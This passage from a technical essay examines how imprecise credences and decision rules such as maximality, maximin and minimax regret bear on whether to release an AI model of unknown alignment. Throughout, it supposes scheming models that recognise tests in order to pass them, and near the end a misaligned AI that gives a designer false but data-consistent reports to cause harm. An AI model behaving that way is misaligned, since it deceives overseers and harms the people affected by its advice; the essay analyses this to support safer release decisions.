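A developer could keep a narrower range by denying that both divisions are symmetric. If each of the three hypotheses has a credence of at least 0.1, each can range from 0.1 to 0.8, and "not intended" ranges from 0.2 to 0.9. These credences are coherent, but the developer has chosen the three-way division over the two-way one, and credal sets were supposed to make that choice unnecessary.

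### Why a vacuous credence doesn't learn

A vacuous credence stays vacuous however much evidence arrives, a problem known as belief inertia. Let x be one function's credence that the model is misaligned, meaning that it lacks the intended values. Let L be the number of times more probable the evidence is if the model is aligned than if it is misaligned. The function's new credence in misalignment is

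x / (x + L(1 − x)).

| Starting range for misalignment | L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 0.47 | 0.001 to 0.08 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.001 to 0.91 | 0.0001 to 0.50 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The last row never changes, because for any final credence there is a function that started high enough to end there. Even if the evidence favours alignment by a million to one, a function that began with odds of nine million to one on misalignment still gives misalignment a credence of 0.9. In the other rows, the evidence divides every function's odds by the same number, so the ratio of the highest odds to the lowest stays the same (81 in the first row). The range of credences narrows only because they all move towards 0.

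Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves every range unchanged. While oversight lasts, for example, the available tests can't separate reward-seeking from scheming, so the range of the developer's relative credences in the two stays the same.

Joyce accepts belief inertia. In a passage Vallinder quotes, Joyce writes that "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires some prior view about how data should change one's beliefs. That is plausible for Joyce's example, a coin of unknown bias, where a person may have no view about what a run of heads indicates. It is much less plausible in the table, where the developer knows that the evidence favours alignment by 10 or 100 to 1. The evidence lowers the credence in misalignment for almost every function in the vacuous set, but functions that started with higher credences fall to the values that others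 had before, so the set's range for misalignment stays the same.

In the table, starting with a narrower range is enough because all the functions assign the same likelihood ratio. It may not be enough if they differ about what later evidence would show. Vallinder proves this for the coin, and the same mathematics applies to a model with an unknown pass rate on some kind of test. Suppose every function starts with a credence between 0.1 and 0.9 that the model will pass the next test, and the model then passes 1,000 tests in a row. One permitted function starts at 0.15 and gives that credence as much weight as if it were based on 16,000 earlier tests with 2,400 passes. After the 1,000 passes, its credence in another pass is only 3,400/17,000, or 0.2. Other permitted functions give their starting credences even more weight and hardly change, so every credence between 0.1 and 0.9 remains in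 the range.

A limit on stubbornness would solve this. If no function's starting opinion could count for more than 20 earlier tests, the lowest credence in another pass would be about 0.98. But the evidence gives no reason to choose 20. Vallinder notes that people with exact credences face a related problem, since some of them could be just as stubborn. But they are at most permitted to be that stubborn, whereas someone whose set must include every function compatible with the evidence has to include the stubborn ones unless something rules them out.

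Some writers propose changing the updating rule so that a person first discards the credence functions that gave the evidence a very low probability, then updates the rest. Suppose an aligned model would pass a test 90% of the time and a misaligned one 9% of the time, and the model passes. If the developer discards every function that gave a pass less than half the probability that the best function gave it, a vacuous credence in misalignment narrows to a range from 0 to about 0.11. With a cut-off of a fifth, the range is 0 to about 0.44. The developer can now learn from the test, but how much depends on the cut-off. If aligned and misaligned models are equally likely to pass, every function gives a pass the same probability, so the developer discards none of them.

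Extreme imprecision about one hypothesis can also prevent evidence from supporting its rival. In *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?*, Dorr imagines two spinners, each with a lamp. The ordinary spinner's lamp lights on a third of spins. For the strange spinner, the chance of any sequence of results is completely imprecise. A fair coin toss decides which spinner someone gets. They spin it 30 times and see the lamp light 10 times. It seems clear that they should become more confident that they have the ordinary spinner. But their lowest credence in this falls from 0.5 to about five in a billion, because one credence function in the set gave probability 1 to the strange spinner producing exactly the sequence they saw.

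A developer who refuses to say anything about how a schemer would behave is in a similar position. However well the model does, the developer's set will include a credence function on which a schemer would be expected to produce exactly that record. Joyce responded to a similar case by saying that people may act as if their credal set were smaller than it is. Dorr objects that this doesn't determine which smaller set they should use. Dorr also argues that observations should sometimes make people more confident, as they do in science, and not merely lead them to act as if they were.

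### When evidence makes a range wider

Evidence can also turn an exact credence into a range, which is called dilation. Suppose a developer has a credence of exactly 0.25 in scheming and gives the model the harder test from earlier, but has a completely imprecise credence that a schemer would recognise the test. By the earlier calculations, the developer's credence in scheming then ranges from 0.10 to 0.25 after a pass and from 0.25 to 0.70 after a failure. Either result makes the credence in scheming less exact, which is reasonable enough because the developer knows whether each result should raise or lower it, but not by how much.

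Roger White devised a more troubling example. In a version about AI, a colleague knows whether the model is a schemer. The colleague paints over both sides of a fair coin so that nobody else can tell which is heads, then writes "schemer" on one side and "not a schemer" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. The colleague tosses the coin, and it lands with "schemer" facing up.

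Before looking, the developer had a credence of 1/2 that the coin landed heads. The coin landed heads if and only if the visible statement is true, so the developer's credence in heads should now equal their credence in scheming, which the fair toss hasn't changed. If that credence is vacuous, the credence in heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. It would have widened just as much if "not a schemer" had faced up, because the credence in heads would then have been 1 minus the credence in scheming, which also ranges from 0 to 1.

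White finds this absurd, because the visible statement seems irrelevant to whether a fair coin landed heads. White also argues that it violates van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which, roughly, a person's present credence should match the credence they expect to have later. The developer knows before looking that their credence in heads will soon range from 0 to 1, so the principle implies that it should already have that range.

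Joyce replies that the developer's belief is the whole set, not the range. Consider a function that gives scheming 0.8. It gives heads 0.8 if "schemer" faces up and 0.2 if "not a schemer" does. These results are equally likely, so the function's expected future credence in heads is 1/2, the same as its present credence. This is true of every other function in the set. The two results also lead to different sets, even though the ranges for heads are identical. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that the puzzle still leads to inconsistent beliefs when combined with Reflection, so defenders of imprecise credences must either give a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept that the credences in White's case should be exact.

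Joyce's reply explains why the visible statement is relevant, since anyone with an exact credence in scheming other than 1/2 would learn something about the coin from it. But dilation still raises problems. The mathematician I. J. Good proved that, roughly speaking, free information has positive expected value for someone with exact credences, and dilation casts doubt on whether this holds for credal sets. Dilation also means that the width of a range doesn't measure how little evidence a person has. The developer knows more after seeing the coin, but has a wider range of credences in heads.

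### Whether neutral support is a probability

A vacuous credence also stays the same however many rivals a hypothesis has. Suppose a developer thinks training could have given a model either of two goals, then learns that it could have given the model any of 100. It seems the developer's confidence in the first goal should fall. Equal point credences would fall from 1/2 to 1/100, but a vacuous credence would still range from 0 to 1.

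This is a good argument if the other 98 goals are new possibilities, but not if someone has merely divided the second goal into 99 more specific versions. A narrower range can depend on the number of rivals. For example, a rule that gives every goal at least half of an equal share gives each of two goals a range of 0.25 to 0.75, and each of 100 goals a range of 0.005 to about 0.5. But the rule gives the same ranges whether the added goals are new possibilities or new descriptions of old ones, so the partition problem returns.

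In *Why Not Bayes*, the philosopher John Norton takes the opposite view, that the principle of indifference is a truism about evidence and the contradictions come from assuming that support must always be a probability. When the evidence is completely neutral, Norton gives the same strength of support, I, to every claim that could be either true or false. Claims that must be true get 1, and claims that cannot be true get 0.

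One of Norton's arguments depends on redescribing the hypotheses. Suppose the evidence gives intended values, reward-seeking and scheming the same support, I. If the developer merges the last two into "not intended" and the evidence is still neutral, "intended" and "not intended" must have equal support. The support for "intended" hasn't changed, so the support for "not intended" is also I. "Not intended" then has the same support as scheming alone, even though reward-seeking also has some. Probabilities can't behave like this, because the probability of "not intended" is the sum of the probabilities of reward-seeking and scheming.

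Norton reaches the same result from two other assumptions. The first is that, if someone knows nothing about a claim, the claim and its negation have equal support. The second is that a claim never has more support than anything it implies. "Scheming" implies "not intended", so it has at most as much support as "not intended", which has the same support as "intended". Likewise, "intended" implies "not scheming", so it has at most as much support as "not scheming", which has the same support as "scheming". "Scheming" and "intended" therefore have equal support.

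Norton thus rejects White's premise that a broader claim has more support than a narrower one if the extra possibilities it allows are still open. Rejecting it is hard to accept as a guide to action, as Eva's example of a bet on the cubes showed. Norton is mainly concerned with how strongly evidence supports a claim, not with bets, but the developer needs credences that can guide a decision.

The value I closely resembles a vacuous credence. Norton accepts that the statistician Peter Walley represents complete neutrality correctly by giving every uncertain claim a lowest probability of 0 and a highest probability of 1, but objects to representing it with a set of probability functions. Every function in such a set gives "not intended" at least as much credence as scheming, so the set still ranks broader claims above the narrower ones they include. Norton considers this a defect because complete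 neutrality should leave no such ranking, but it is an advantage for a developer because the ranking follows from logic, without any evidence about the model. In *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, Elkin (2017) also defends credal sets as a model of complete ignorance against Norton's criticisms, but finds that they have shortcomings in inductive reasoning.

Norton's account may also require more ignorance than a developer has. When someone points to an asymmetry between two claims, Norton replies that we need only suppose the person judging them knows less, until the symmetry returns. A developer with training records and test results can't pretend to know less.

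Still, Norton usefully warns against using probabilities without facts to support them. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that there is only one possible world that contains nothing and infinitely many that contain something, so the probability that nothing exists is 0. Norton thinks no calculation can extract such a strong conclusion from so little information. A strict counting argument for scheming is similar when it relies only on the number of goals that would lead to scheming.

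### Where the endpoints come from

If updating can't narrow a vacuous credence, the developer needs to start with a narrower range, which the evidence sometimes provides. Suppose a developer has good grounds for a credence of 0.6 that a model wants long-term power and 0.7 that it can recognise tests, but doesn't know how the two are related. The credence that both are true must then lie between 0.3 and 0.6. It can't exceed the smaller of the two credences, and it can't be less than 0.3, the amount by which their sum exceeds 1.

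For the hypotheses about the model's values, there may be no such starting credences. Vallinder argues that someone who relies on evidence alone must begin with a vacuous credence in every claim that could be true or false. A rule such as "match your credence to the known chance" applies only once the chance is known, so it doesn't determine how likely each possible chance is. Anyone who starts with a narrower range must therefore add something the evidence doesn't provide. Vallinder concludes that the choice of a starting set is largely subjective, which removes much of the advantage credal sets were supposed to have over exact credences.

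Symmetry doesn't determine the endpoints. Suppose a developer requires a credence of at least 0.1 in every hypothesis on a list. If the list contains intended values, reward-seeking, scheming and mixtures, the credence in scheming can range from 0.1 to 0.7. If the developer splits scheming into seven hypotheses with different goals, the list has ten hypotheses, so each must get exactly 0.1 and the total credence in scheming must be 0.7. If the developer adds an eleventh hypothesis, no coherent credences meet the minimum. Joyce's principle would permit the first set of credences for the four-hypothesis list and the second for the ten-hypothesis list, and would equally permit a minimum of 0.05 or 0.01.

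Dorr questions whether people should demand a principled basis for every feature of their beliefs. In everyday life, people form reasonable credences, exact or not, without being able to derive them from first principles. Dorr suggests working backwards from judgements about what one should believe after certain observations. For example, a developer might judge that after evidence favouring alignment by 100 to 1, the credence in misalignment should be at most 0.1. The odds on misalignment would then be at most 1 to 9 after the evidence and at most 100 to 9 before it, so the starting range has an upper limit of about 0.92.

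Another developer might have good reasons to set the limit after the same evidence at 0.01, which would put the upper end of the starting range at about 0.5. The two developers would disagree about how much evidence it should take to trust a model. Experience with earlier models could help settle that disagreement, unlike one about how many hypotheses to list, which isn't about any model.

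## Whether to deploy when credences are imprecise

An exact credence gives a developer one ranking of the options by expected value, but a range of credences can give several. If every ranking puts withholding a model above releasing it, the developer can withhold it without settling on an exact credence. If the rankings conflict, the developer needs another rule for choosing.

### One release decision under five rules

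The following example uses invented values. Let p be the developer's credence that a model is misaligned. The expected values of the options are:

- full release: 1 − 10p
- limited release: 0.4 − p
- withholding the model: 0

Full release is worth 1 if the model is aligned and −9 if it is misaligned, while limited release is worth 0.4 if it is aligned and −0.6 if it is misaligned. If p is the probability of misalignment, full release is best when p is below 1/15 (about 0.067), limited release is best between 1/15 and 0.4, and withholding is best above 0.4. Suppose the developer's credences in misalignment range from 0.02 to 0.3.

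*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) discusses a rule called maximality, which forbids an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every function in the credal set. Suppose at first that the developer can only release the model fully or withhold it. Full release has an expected value of 0.8 at a credence of 0.02 and −2 at a credence of 0.3, so each option is better at some credence in the range, and maximality permits both.

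A third option, limited release, is worth between 0.1 and 0.38, which is more than withholding at every credence in the range. Adding it therefore makes withholding impermissible under maximality. Full release is still permissible, because it beats limited release when p is below 1/15. Mogensen points out that, under maximality, a new option can rule out one of two previously permissible options while leaving the other permissible. A developer who can't decide between full release and withholding therefore has a reason to look for a third option.

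E-admissibility, which Mogensen calls the liberal rule, permits an option only if at least one function in the set gives it the highest expected value. Here it agrees with maximality, but the two rules can disagree about compromises. Suppose the only limited release available has poor monitoring and is worth 0.3 − 4p. It beats withholding at low credences and full release at high ones, so maximality permits it. But it is never the best of the three options, because full release beats it when p is below about 0.117 and withholding beats it when p is above 0.075. E-admissibility therefore forbids the limited release, although the rule would permit it if either of the other two options were the only alternative. Mogensen counts this dependence on the whole list of options against E-admissibility. One could also count it in the rule's favour, since the poorly monitored release is not the best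 option at any credence in the range.

The other three rules usually pick a single option. Maximin expected utility picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. With the original limited release, the lowest expected values are −2 for full release, 0.1 for limited release and 0 for withholding, so maximin picks limited release.

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available at each credence, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Limited release falls short by at most 0.42, when the credence is 0.02 and full release is best. Withholding can fall short by as much as 0.8 and full release by as much as 2.1, so this rule also picks limited release.

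The Hurwicz rule scores each option by a weighted average of its highest and lowest expected values. With weight a on the highest value, full release scores 2.8a − 2 and limited release scores 0.28a + 0.1. The rule picks limited release unless a is above 5/6.

### Wider ranges and equal credences

If the upper end of the range rises from 0.3 to 0.45, limited release can be worth as little as −0.05. It then no longer beats withholding at every credence in the range, so maximality and E-admissibility permit all three options. Maximin now recommends withholding, which gives up a possible gain of 0.38 to avoid a possible loss of 0.05. Maximin also recommends withholding when the credence is vacuous, ranging from 0 to 1.

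| Rule | 0.02 to 0.3 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | full or limited | any option | any option |
| E-admissibility | full or limited | any option | any option |
| Maximin expected utility | limited | withhold | withhold |
| Minimax regret | limited | limited | limited |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | limited | limited | withhold |

Minimax regret gives the steadiest recommendations in the table, but they can depend on options that the developer rejects. Suppose the credence is vacuous and the developer can also retrain the model from scratch, which is worth −2 if the model was aligned and 1 if it was misaligned. The largest regret is now 10 for full release, 1.6 for limited release, 1 for withholding and 3 for retraining. Adding the option to retrain changes the rule's recommendation from limited release to withholding, even though the rule doesn't recommend retraining.

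Mogensen objects that maximin makes people act as if the worst estimate for each option were correct, which may be rationally permissible but surely isn't required. Maximin can also lead a developer to pay to avoid free information. In the painted coin example, seeing the top face widens the credence in heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. If a bet on heads costs 0.4 and pays 1, its expected value is 0.1 before looking. After looking, its lowest expected value is −0.4, so a developer who follows maximin will refuse it. They would therefore pay almost 0.1 to bet without looking first. And because a vacuous credence never narrows, a developer who combines one with maximin will withhold the model whatever its test results.

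The principle of indifference gives an exact credence, so the developer does not have to choose a rule. But that credence depends on how the developer divides the possibilities. If the developer divides them into "aligned" and "misaligned", p is 1/2 and limited release is worth −0.1, so the developer should withhold the model. If the developer instead lists "misaligned" and two kinds of aligned model, one that does as instructed and one that acts in the developer's long-term interest, p is 1/3. Limited release is then worth about 0.07 and is the best option.

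A developer who can't choose between these partitions could use the range of credences from 1/3 to 1/2. Full release is worth less than withholding at every credence in that range, so maximality forbids full release but permits the other two options.

### When a rule permits everything

A rule that permits every option still lets a developer act, so it doesn't cause the paralysis that people often attribute to imprecise credences. The worry is that it rules nothing out, not even a full release that may be worth −9.

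Mogensen argues that maximality may be this permissive about many attempts to do good. The main example compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Saving a life is better than granting a wish, other things equal. But saving lives may make the future population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children, and either change could be good or bad. Population size may in turn affect the environment, the pace of invention and the risk of human extinction, and small changes in that risk could outweigh everything else.

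If the evidence about these effects is ambiguous enough, at least one function in a reasonable person's credal set will favour Make-A-Wish, and maximality will then permit a donation to either charity. Mogensen admits that there is no proof that credences must be so spread out, and that the argument rests largely on intuition. Mogensen also claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out, not that it is correct. Mogensen is inclined to believe the usual ranking of the charities but can't find a decision theory that supports it without understating the uncertainty.

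Anthony DiGiovanni defends imprecise beliefs in *Should you go with your best guess?*, using the example of work towards a pause in AI development. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might bind only careful developers and let reckless ones overtake them. Someone who has thought hard about this may be unable to say whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, yet not think the two equally likely. DiGiovanni thinks such a person shouldn't have to pick a side.

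On this view, a person should use expected consequences to narrow the options only as far as the evidence allows, then choose on other grounds, such as moral constraints or a duty to end present wrongs. In the release example, a developer might reject full release because it would expose people to a danger they haven't agreed to. This is a real reason that doesn't require a more exact credence, but it won't always settle the matter. If withholding the model would break a promise to customers, the developer has to weigh one moral reason against another, and that comparison may be just as unclear.

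DiGiovanni also replies that maximality works well for ordinary goals. No plausible credence function makes wandering blindly in the road safer than walking on the pavement. If the rule gives little guidance to someone who wants to make the whole future go as well as possible, the problem may be that goal. A release decision falls between these cases. Harm to users in the first year is like the traffic, but effects on competition between AI companies and on the long-term future are more like the effects of bed nets. Suppose such effects could add anything from −0.2 to 0.2 to the value of limited release. At a credence of 0.3, the lowest value of limited release then falls from 0.1 to −0.1, so maximality again permits withholding. A developer who includes every distant effect may therefore get no guidance from a range of credences that gave guidance when only near-term effects were counted.

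DiGiovanni notes that further research may not help either. If credence in misalignment ranges from 0.02 to 0.45, passing a test with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 lowers the upper end only to about 0.42, and maximality still permits all three options.

One way to get an answer is to take a weighted average of the functions in the set. DiGiovanni objects that if the evidence doesn't determine the weights, using equal weights brings back the problem of choosing a parameterisation. Suppose the credences in the set range from 0.001 to 0.3. Equal weights over the credence p give an average of about 0.15, which favours limited release, while equal weights over the logarithm of the odds give an average of about 0.06, which favours full release.

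Another objection is that exact forecasts of political events do better than chance, so people who refuse to give exact numbers may be discarding information. DiGiovanni accepts that exact forecasts can carry information but doubts that success in geopolitics tells us much about the far future. The same doubt applies to credences about models' values. Political forecasters can compare their predictions with what happened, but a developer can't check its credences if it can never find out whether well-behaved models were reward-seekers or schemers.

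### Replies from the essay competition

In August 2026 an online effective altruism forum held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) for responses to DiGiovanni's work. According to Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026), the accompanying competition drew 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, saw promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds, and they did not award a special prize of up to $50,000.

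Elliott Thornley argues that, under standard assumptions, if no function in the set makes an option best, some mixture of the other options has a higher expected value than it under every function. A mixture chooses between options at random. For example, releasing the model fully with probability 0.4 and otherwise withholding it has an expected value of 0.4 − 4p, which is always 0.1 more than that of the poorly monitored release. So even someone who accepts maximality can rule out such options when mixtures are available. Thornley suggests choosing an option that is uniquely best under at least one function in the set.

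This partly answers the charge that imprecise beliefs permit everything, but it doesn't help the developer much. Full release is uniquely best at 0.02, so it passes Thornley's test, even though it is worth −2 at 0.3. Clifton calls being best under one function "a very thin form of support", because the same option may look terrible under another. Clifton would not let such support override other moral views, and also questions whether people with imprecise beliefs must prefer such mixtures. A developer might reasonably refuse to let a random draw decide whether to release a possibly dangerous model.

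Magnus Vinding objects that under maximality, a single credence function that ranks two options differently from the rest can turn a clear preference into no preference. Vinding proposes degrees of preference instead. One suggested measure divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected values by half the sum of the ranges' widths. A result above 1 means the ranges don't overlap.

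| Range of p | Degree to which limited release is better than withholding |
|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.3 | 1.71 |
| 0.02 to 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.20 |

The measure falls gradually as the range widens, but maximality switches from forbidding withholding to permitting it when the upper end passes 0.4. The developer gets some guidance in every row.

But the measure depends on the endpoints even where maximality doesn't. Mogensen comments on the essay that maximality is meant to answer the yes-or-no question of whether to prefer one option to another, and that Vinding could have said more about how degrees of preference fit in. Clifton thinks the edges of a credal set are in practice too fuzzy for even a degree of preference to be determinate. Clifton also objects that the measure violates independence, so adding the same further consequence to both options can reverse their order.

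The other second-prize essay, by an author writing as Impartial Partially, defends a form of "bracketing", which means basing decisions on the consequences one can assess. This form compares acts person by person, and one act is preferable to another if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone. This could let a developer act on known harms to particular users while setting aside effects on people for whom it is unclear which act is better. Mogensen replies that the result seems to depend on how one individuates people. If we invent a name for whoever would be in a certain position under one act, the other act may be certain to be worse for the person with that name. The approach then needs a privileged way to divide up people, much as the principle of indifference needs a privileged way to divide up hypotheses. DiGiovanni likes the essay's method but doubts that bracketing will give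 much practical guidance, because many acts are good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

Jim Buhler's essay *The Train to Arbitraryland* starts with a choice where one option is clearly better, then gradually adds sources of uncertainty and ways for that option to backfire. The aim is to find where, if anywhere, a justified preference becomes arbitrary, and whether this happens before the choices become realistic. A developer could do the same with releases, starting with a harmless model on one isolated computer and adding users, abilities and access one at a time. For some of the early steps, release may well be the better option under every credence in the range.

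### Two decisions in a row

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that imprecise credences lead to trouble when choices come one after another. Suppose someone will get two offers in quick succession and knows this in advance. Applied to a model's values, the bets could be:

- Bet A wins $15 if the model is aligned and loses $10 if it is misaligned.
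- Bet B wins $15 if the model is misaligned and loses $10 if it is aligned.

Anyone who accepts both bets gains $5 whether or not the model is misaligned, so it seems irrational to refuse both. If h is the credence in misalignment, Bet A is worth 15 − 25h dollars and Bet B is worth 25h − 10. Bet A is favourable when h is below 0.6 and Bet B when h is above 0.4, so a person with an exact credence always has reason to accept at least one. But if h ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, Bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Maximality and E-admissibility then permit the person to refuse each bet when it comes. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have exact credences.

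A company could miss out on a sure gain in the same way if it divides its decisions between committees. One committee considers a release with the payoffs of Bet A. Another considers a safeguard with the payoffs of Bet B, because it is valuable if the model is misaligned and a waste of money otherwise. Each committee can justify saying no with a credence in the company's range, although approving both would certainly have left the company better off.

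One reply is to apply maximality to whole plans. Accepting both bets is worth $5 under every function and refusing both is worth $0, so maximality forbids the plan of refusing both. This works if the person makes a plan and keeps to it. But if someone has already refused Bet A and considers only the outcomes still open, maximality permits them to refuse Bet B too. To avoid refusing both, they have to let their earlier refusal count, even though it doesn't change the possible outcomes of accepting or refusing Bet B.

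Maximin gives the right result if the person reasons backwards from the second offer. If they have accepted Bet A, they will also accept Bet B, because the two bets together guarantee $5, while Bet A alone has a worst expected value of −$5. If they have refused Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B, because its worst expected value is −$7.50. They can foresee this at the start, so they accept Bet A. Another idea is that refusing Bet A narrows the person's range to the credences that justify the refusal, which commits them to accepting Bet B. Elga objects that this would change their beliefs without any new evidence about the bets.

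Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sarah Moss offers a different defence, based on an analogy with moral dilemmas. On her account, a person with imprecise credences acts on one exact credence that they identify with at the time, although their imprecise state doesn't force them to choose that one. No single credence justifies refusing both bets, so a person who refuses both must have changed their mind in between. This can be reasonable, as it can be for someone torn between two duties.

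This describes indecision well, but it does little to constrain a company. A developer could identify with a credence of 0.02 when releasing one model and 0.3 when withholding a competitor's model with the same record. To prevent this, the developer would have to write down the credence it acted on and explain any later change.

### Experiments with worst-case planning

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a form of maximin. The agent is based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that separates ordinary uncertainty, where an agent can assign probabilities, from "Knightian" uncertainty, where it has no basis for assigning them. The agent averages over the first kind and plans for the worst case of the second. A special updating rule keeps its later choices consistent with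 its earlier plans.

In one experiment, an infra-Bayesian agent repeatedly chose between two levers. The first gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process reset both probabilities before every round, so past results did not help predict later ones. The agent always chose the second lever because its worst case was better. This guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4 and a regret of at most 0.3 per round, whereas always choosing the first lever could have led to a regret of 0.5. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, but they acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second lever.

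The infra-Bayesian agent would have stuck with the second lever even if the first had kept paying out more. The researchers defend this as the right response to a process that might be adversarial. A developer can likewise be right to ignore a model's good test results if the model might be a schemer that recognises tests, but not if the tests are informative.

A second experiment is closer to a release decision. One lever gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents had to learn which was which. The better lever also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000 in "risky" worlds, but not in "safe" ones. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while each Bayesian agent started with an exact credence.

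| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, credence 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, credence 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, credence 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the lever that currently looked best. A version that explored more did slightly better with the mistaken credence, but its median regret was still 595.2 and its catastrophe rate was 64.5%.

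Worst-case planning thus protected the agent from a disastrous prior but did no better than a good one. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was also about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent's catastrophes caused an average loss of about 15 per run, but it still did better when this loss was counted in full.

The prior that failed was also very far from the truth. The reported figures fit 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time an agent pulls the trapped lever. With those figures, the better lever is worth 0.4 more per round in a safe world and 9.6 less in a risky one. An agent that knows which lever is which should therefore avoid the better one if its credence in a risky world is above 0.04, so a Bayesian agent that started at 0.05 should have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one. The experiment is good evidence that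 a confident and mistaken prior is dangerous, but it doesn't show that a developer needs a range of credences to avoid such a prior.

A worst-case rule gives up less average performance if the range of credences can narrow. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) applies maximin to credal sets derived from data. Each set contains every probability distribution that makes the relevant data at least a chosen fraction as probable as the best-fitting distribution does. The set is smaller when there are more similar past cases. The researchers report that the method reliably avoids catastrophic decisions in classification and reinforcement learning while giving up little average performance. As the chosen fraction approaches zero, the set grows to include every distribution, and maximin then picks the option whose worst possible outcome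 is best, whatever the data are.

### Whether a range is less arbitrary than a number

The endpoints of a range can be as hard to justify as an exact credence, and they can determine what a developer may do. In the release example, maximality forbids withholding the model if the upper end of the range is 0.39 and permits it if the upper end is 0.41. Few developers could justify choosing one of these numbers over the other. Ignoring a small margin at each end of the range doesn't remove the problem, because the verdict then changes at a different number.

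DiGiovanni accepts that the endpoints are vague and that any exact range is partly arbitrary, but argues that having to make some arbitrary choices is no reason to make all of them arbitrarily. This seems right. In the example, if the developer can defend only the claim that p is below 0.4, it can justify choosing limited release over withholding, but the choice between limited and full release remains open. An exact credence of 0.05 would settle that choice in favour of full release, without any evidence to support it.

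The endpoints can also matter less as evidence arrives. Suppose five comparable models were all aligned, and the developer forms a range with the method that Löhr and colleagues use. A misalignment rate of p would give that record a probability of (1 − p)⁵. If the developer keeps every rate that makes the record at least a tenth as probable as the best-fitting rate does, the range runs from 0 to 0.37, and maximality forbids withholding. With a cut-off of a hundredth, it runs from 0 to 0.60, and maximality permits withholding. With 20 such models, the upper ends are 0.11 and 0.21, so the choice between these cut-offs no longer affects the decision. However, the developer would have to know that the earlier models were aligned, and people may have observed only that they behaved well.

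Tests can have the same effect. The harder test from the earlier example has a likelihood ratio of one third when the model passes. If the range starts at 0.02 to 0.3, the model must pass twice before the whole range falls below 1/15, where every rule recommends full release. If the range starts at 0.02 to 0.45, the model must pass three times, so the arbitrary difference between the upper ends adds one test. Ranges have no advantage over exact credences here, because exact credences of 0.3 and 0.45 would also require two and three passes.

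The choice of a decision rule can also reintroduce arbitrariness. With the range from 0.02 to 0.45, a developer using maximin would withhold the model, while one using minimax regret would release it in a limited form, and the evidence about the model doesn't help decide which rule is better. But the rules express different attitudes to risk, which people can debate openly, whereas an exact prior can hide the same attitude in what looks like a factual estimate. A regulator could, for example, require developers to use maximin for dangers to the public without claiming to know how likely misalignment is.

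Maximality and E-admissibility can permit several options, leaving the developer to choose among them. With the range from 0.02 to 0.3, they permit both full and limited release. The developer might choose limited release because it falls short of the best option by at most 0.42, while full release can fall short by 2.1. It might also choose limited release because it is easier to reverse, a consideration that formal models of delegation address but the values in this example leave out. Either reason would be a better basis for the decision than an exact credence with no support. But if the developer chooses full release simply because maximality permits it, the decision is as arbitrary as if it had picked a credence of 0.02.

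## Limited delegation, testing and licensing when alignment is unknown

A developer who can't justify an exact credence in misalignment can still limit what a misaligned model could do, or look for evidence that makes the starting credence matter less. Economists, philosophers and safety engineers have studied ways to do both. Most of their methods still use a probability of misalignment, but a rough one is sometimes enough.

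### How much to tell an AI

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a designer who must decide which patients should get a risky treatment. The designer gains 1 for each treated patient who needs it, loses 1 for each treated patient who doesn't, and gets 0 for each untreated patient. The designer knows from past data what share of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. The designer can give an AI another patient attribute and ask how it relates to the need for treatment. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned AI tries to minimise the designer's payoff. The misaligned AI's report must still match the known share, or the designer will detect the lie.

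Suppose 40% of patients need the treatment, and the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, so the designer gets 0.4 per patient. At worst, the smaller group again contains exactly those patients, but the AI reports that nobody in it needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the data. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6 per patient.

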